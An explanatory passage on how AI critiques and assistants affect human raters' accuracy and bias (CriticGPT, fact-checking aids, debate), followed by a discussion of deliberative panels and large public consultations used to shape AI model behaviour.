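*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind assistant that automates much of this work. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On difficult sentences, raters who saw the claims and the reasoning were not clearly more accurate than raters without help. Raters never saw the claims without the reasoning, so we don't know how splitting alone would affect accuracy.

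### Critiques from a model

A critique points out a specific flaw in an answer. Confirming that a program has a particular bug is usually easier than finding the bug, so a rater may be able to use a critique that she couldn't have written.

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw in short summaries of long passages (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some labelers also saw eight critiques from a model. Six labelers worked on each question, covering three kinds of summary with and without critiques. In one kind, the writer had planted a flaw. Labelers found 27% of the planted flaws without critiques and 45% with them.

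Help had little effect on how long labelers took, apart from the extra minutes they spent writing down more flaws. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But assisted labelers made more criticisms of both kinds. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Critiques also made labelers stricter, lowering their average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare two answers but found that harder to work with, so their results don't show whether critiques improve comparisons.

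In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. They then trained a model called CriticGPT to write reviews that contractors rated highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

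CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. On naturally occurring bugs, their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer false alarms, though still more than those of people working alone. The experiment measured the quality of the reviews, but not whether CriticGPT's comments saved reviewers time.

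A developer can adjust how many problems such a critic reports. McAleese and colleagues had it generate 28 partial or complete critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}.$$

Raising λ favors longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more false ones. The best setting for training is unknown, because finding it would mean collecting ratings and training a separate assistant at each setting. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but acknowledged that a critic could also give raters a new shared bias.

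CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment, because CriticGPT had already selected the suspicious answers. CriticGPT is still useful for finding old ratings worth checking again.

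Newer AI critics still make incorrect criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged 92.3% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct, compared with 82% to 86% for three AI reviewers, though the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. A rater with five minutes and no background in the subject may not be able to identify the incorrect criticisms that an expert with an hour could discard.

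### When raters rely on the assistant too much

A wrong critique can mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right. Jain and colleagues measured this with sentences written by Gemini. They focused on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where their assistant was least confident, since a developer would send such items to people. The assistant's own verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

The researchers tested ten conditions with about 72 people in each. A rating took a little over four minutes on average across all ten. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

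| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw the assistant's full output did best when the assistant was right, but lost that advantage when it was wrong. The quotations alone gave raters material to consider without a conclusion to copy, and raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only clear improvement among the nine kinds of help.

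Whether an assistant helps on average depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability p, its effect on accuracy is

$$p \times \text{gain when right} - (1-p) \times \text{loss when wrong}.$$

The full output brought a gain of 14.7 points on sentences where the assistant was right. With p = 0.605, a loss of 22.5 points on the other sentences would cancel that gain. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the same gain and loss would leave a net gain of almost 13 points. Help that works well on ordinary items can therefore be useless on the hard ones that are left for people to rate.

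Even when the assistant improves raters' average accuracy, their remaining mistakes are more likely to be shared, and a majority vote doesn't remove a shared bias as it reduces independent errors. Suppose raters working alone each have a 61.5% chance of being right on a sentence, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right 67% of the time. If the same misleading explanation from the assistant lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 43% of the time.

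*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example of how a shared critique might reduce disagreement. Four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The example covers only one paper, so the narrower range could be due to chance.

Raters' confidence isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. In one of their studies, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Some first read arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy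 where the model was wrong but not overall.

A participant in that second study could have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model, so help is useful only if participants who receive it score higher than that. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

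Showing raters a debate in which AI argues both sides can reduce the influence that a single AI adviser would have. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after advice from one AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

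Debate didn't help in Jain and colleagues' experiment. It gave raters twice as much text to read as any other condition, and they may have ignored it. The assistant also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides. So the benefit of debate may depend on how good the arguments are and whether raters have time to read them.

The value of help also changes as raters gain experience. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' project, more experienced raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the full output with confidence scores made raters less accurate. A developer should therefore keep testing an assistant after introducing it, for example by mixing in answers with known flaws and critiques with known mistakes. Asking raters to record a first choice before they see any advice can make them rely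 on it less, and lets the developer see which choices the advice changed.

### How a discussion panel works

Critiques help most with factual mistakes. They can't settle how blunt an assistant should be or whether it should give its opinion on a political question. A developer might want the views of a representative group that has had time to think about those questions.

Organizers usually invite people at random or fill quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region. Members read balanced background material, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, often with a facilitator. They then vote, preferably in private, or draft recommendations.

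A developer can use the result in two ways. If the panel votes on pairs of answers, each vote is a comparison that can train a reward model directly. If the panel agrees on written rules, an AI judge can use them to choose between thousands of pairs of answers, and those choices can train the assistant. The rules apply to far more prompts than the votes do, but the judge has to interpret them. Given a rule such as "be honest but kind", it must still decide how firmly to correct the user who thinks she is back to £30,000.

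Careful consultation can be slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the US system for allocating donated kidneys. Patient groups and doctors praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors, but it took 20 years to complete.

### Three large consultations

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults what rules an AI should follow, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, but did not discuss them. Anthropic turned widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's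 own principles and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

In collective alignment work published in August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide. They ranked possible answers to questions involving contested values and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two differed. Participants didn't discuss their views with each other, and the immediate result was a revised document, not a newly trained model.

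The "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system from 2024, came closest to a discussion. Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many statements of common ground, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting formula combined the predicted rankings to select a few statements. Participants ranked these, criticized the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

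The exchange took about 15 minutes per question, or 75 minutes in total for a group of five. At the £9 an hour that crowd workers earned in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, that time would cost about £11. Participants never talked to each other directly, but they responded to a text that reflected everyone's opinions.

Tessler and colleagues report that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. That could be a fault if the aim is to reflect a group's opinions, but not if it is to find something everyone can accept.

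| | Participants | Form of discussion | Opinions afterwards | What the results changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 | None; statements and votes | Not compared | Written principles and a trained model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment work | Over 1,000 | None; rankings and reasons | Not compared | The Model Spec |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 | Written, through an AI mediator | Groups less divided | The mediator's own models |

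The last project trained its reward model on participants' rankings and its draft-writing model on their highest-rated statements. None of the three projects trained a general assistant on conclusions people had reached by talking to one another.

### What a panel costs in coverage and independence

Discussion takes time that could go to separate ratings. If 100 people meet for 12 hours and spend half an hour on each question, they cover 24 questions. At the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, the same 1,200 hours would produce about 17,000 individual ratings. A panel therefore makes sense for questions that affect many answers, such as when an assistant should volunteer criticism.

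Getting a representative panel is also hard. If a developer invites 10,000 people at random and 400 accept, it can choose 100 of them to match the population by age, sex and region. But people willing to give up a weekend to discuss AI may differ from others of the same age, sex and region. Pay and childcare can persuade more people to come, though they won't eliminate self-selection.

Once the discussion starts, members stop being independent. If ten people talk for an hour and two of them take up half of it, the other eight get less than four minutes each. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information remains when people in the same group give similar answers:

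$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of people, m is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation between the votes of people in the same group. With 100 people in ten groups and a correlation of 0.2, the votes are worth about 36 independent ones. Groups of five would raise that to 56 if the correlation stayed the same. If each of the ten original groups became unanimous, the 100 votes would be worth only ten independent ones.

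Members may agree because someone made a good argument, so similar votes aren't necessarily a problem. To measure the discussion's effect, a developer could take private votes before and after it, and give a second, randomly chosen group the same background material without the discussion. Any difference between the two groups' final votes would come from the discussion and not the reading. On factual questions, the developer could also check whether the discussion made people's judgments more careful or only more alike.
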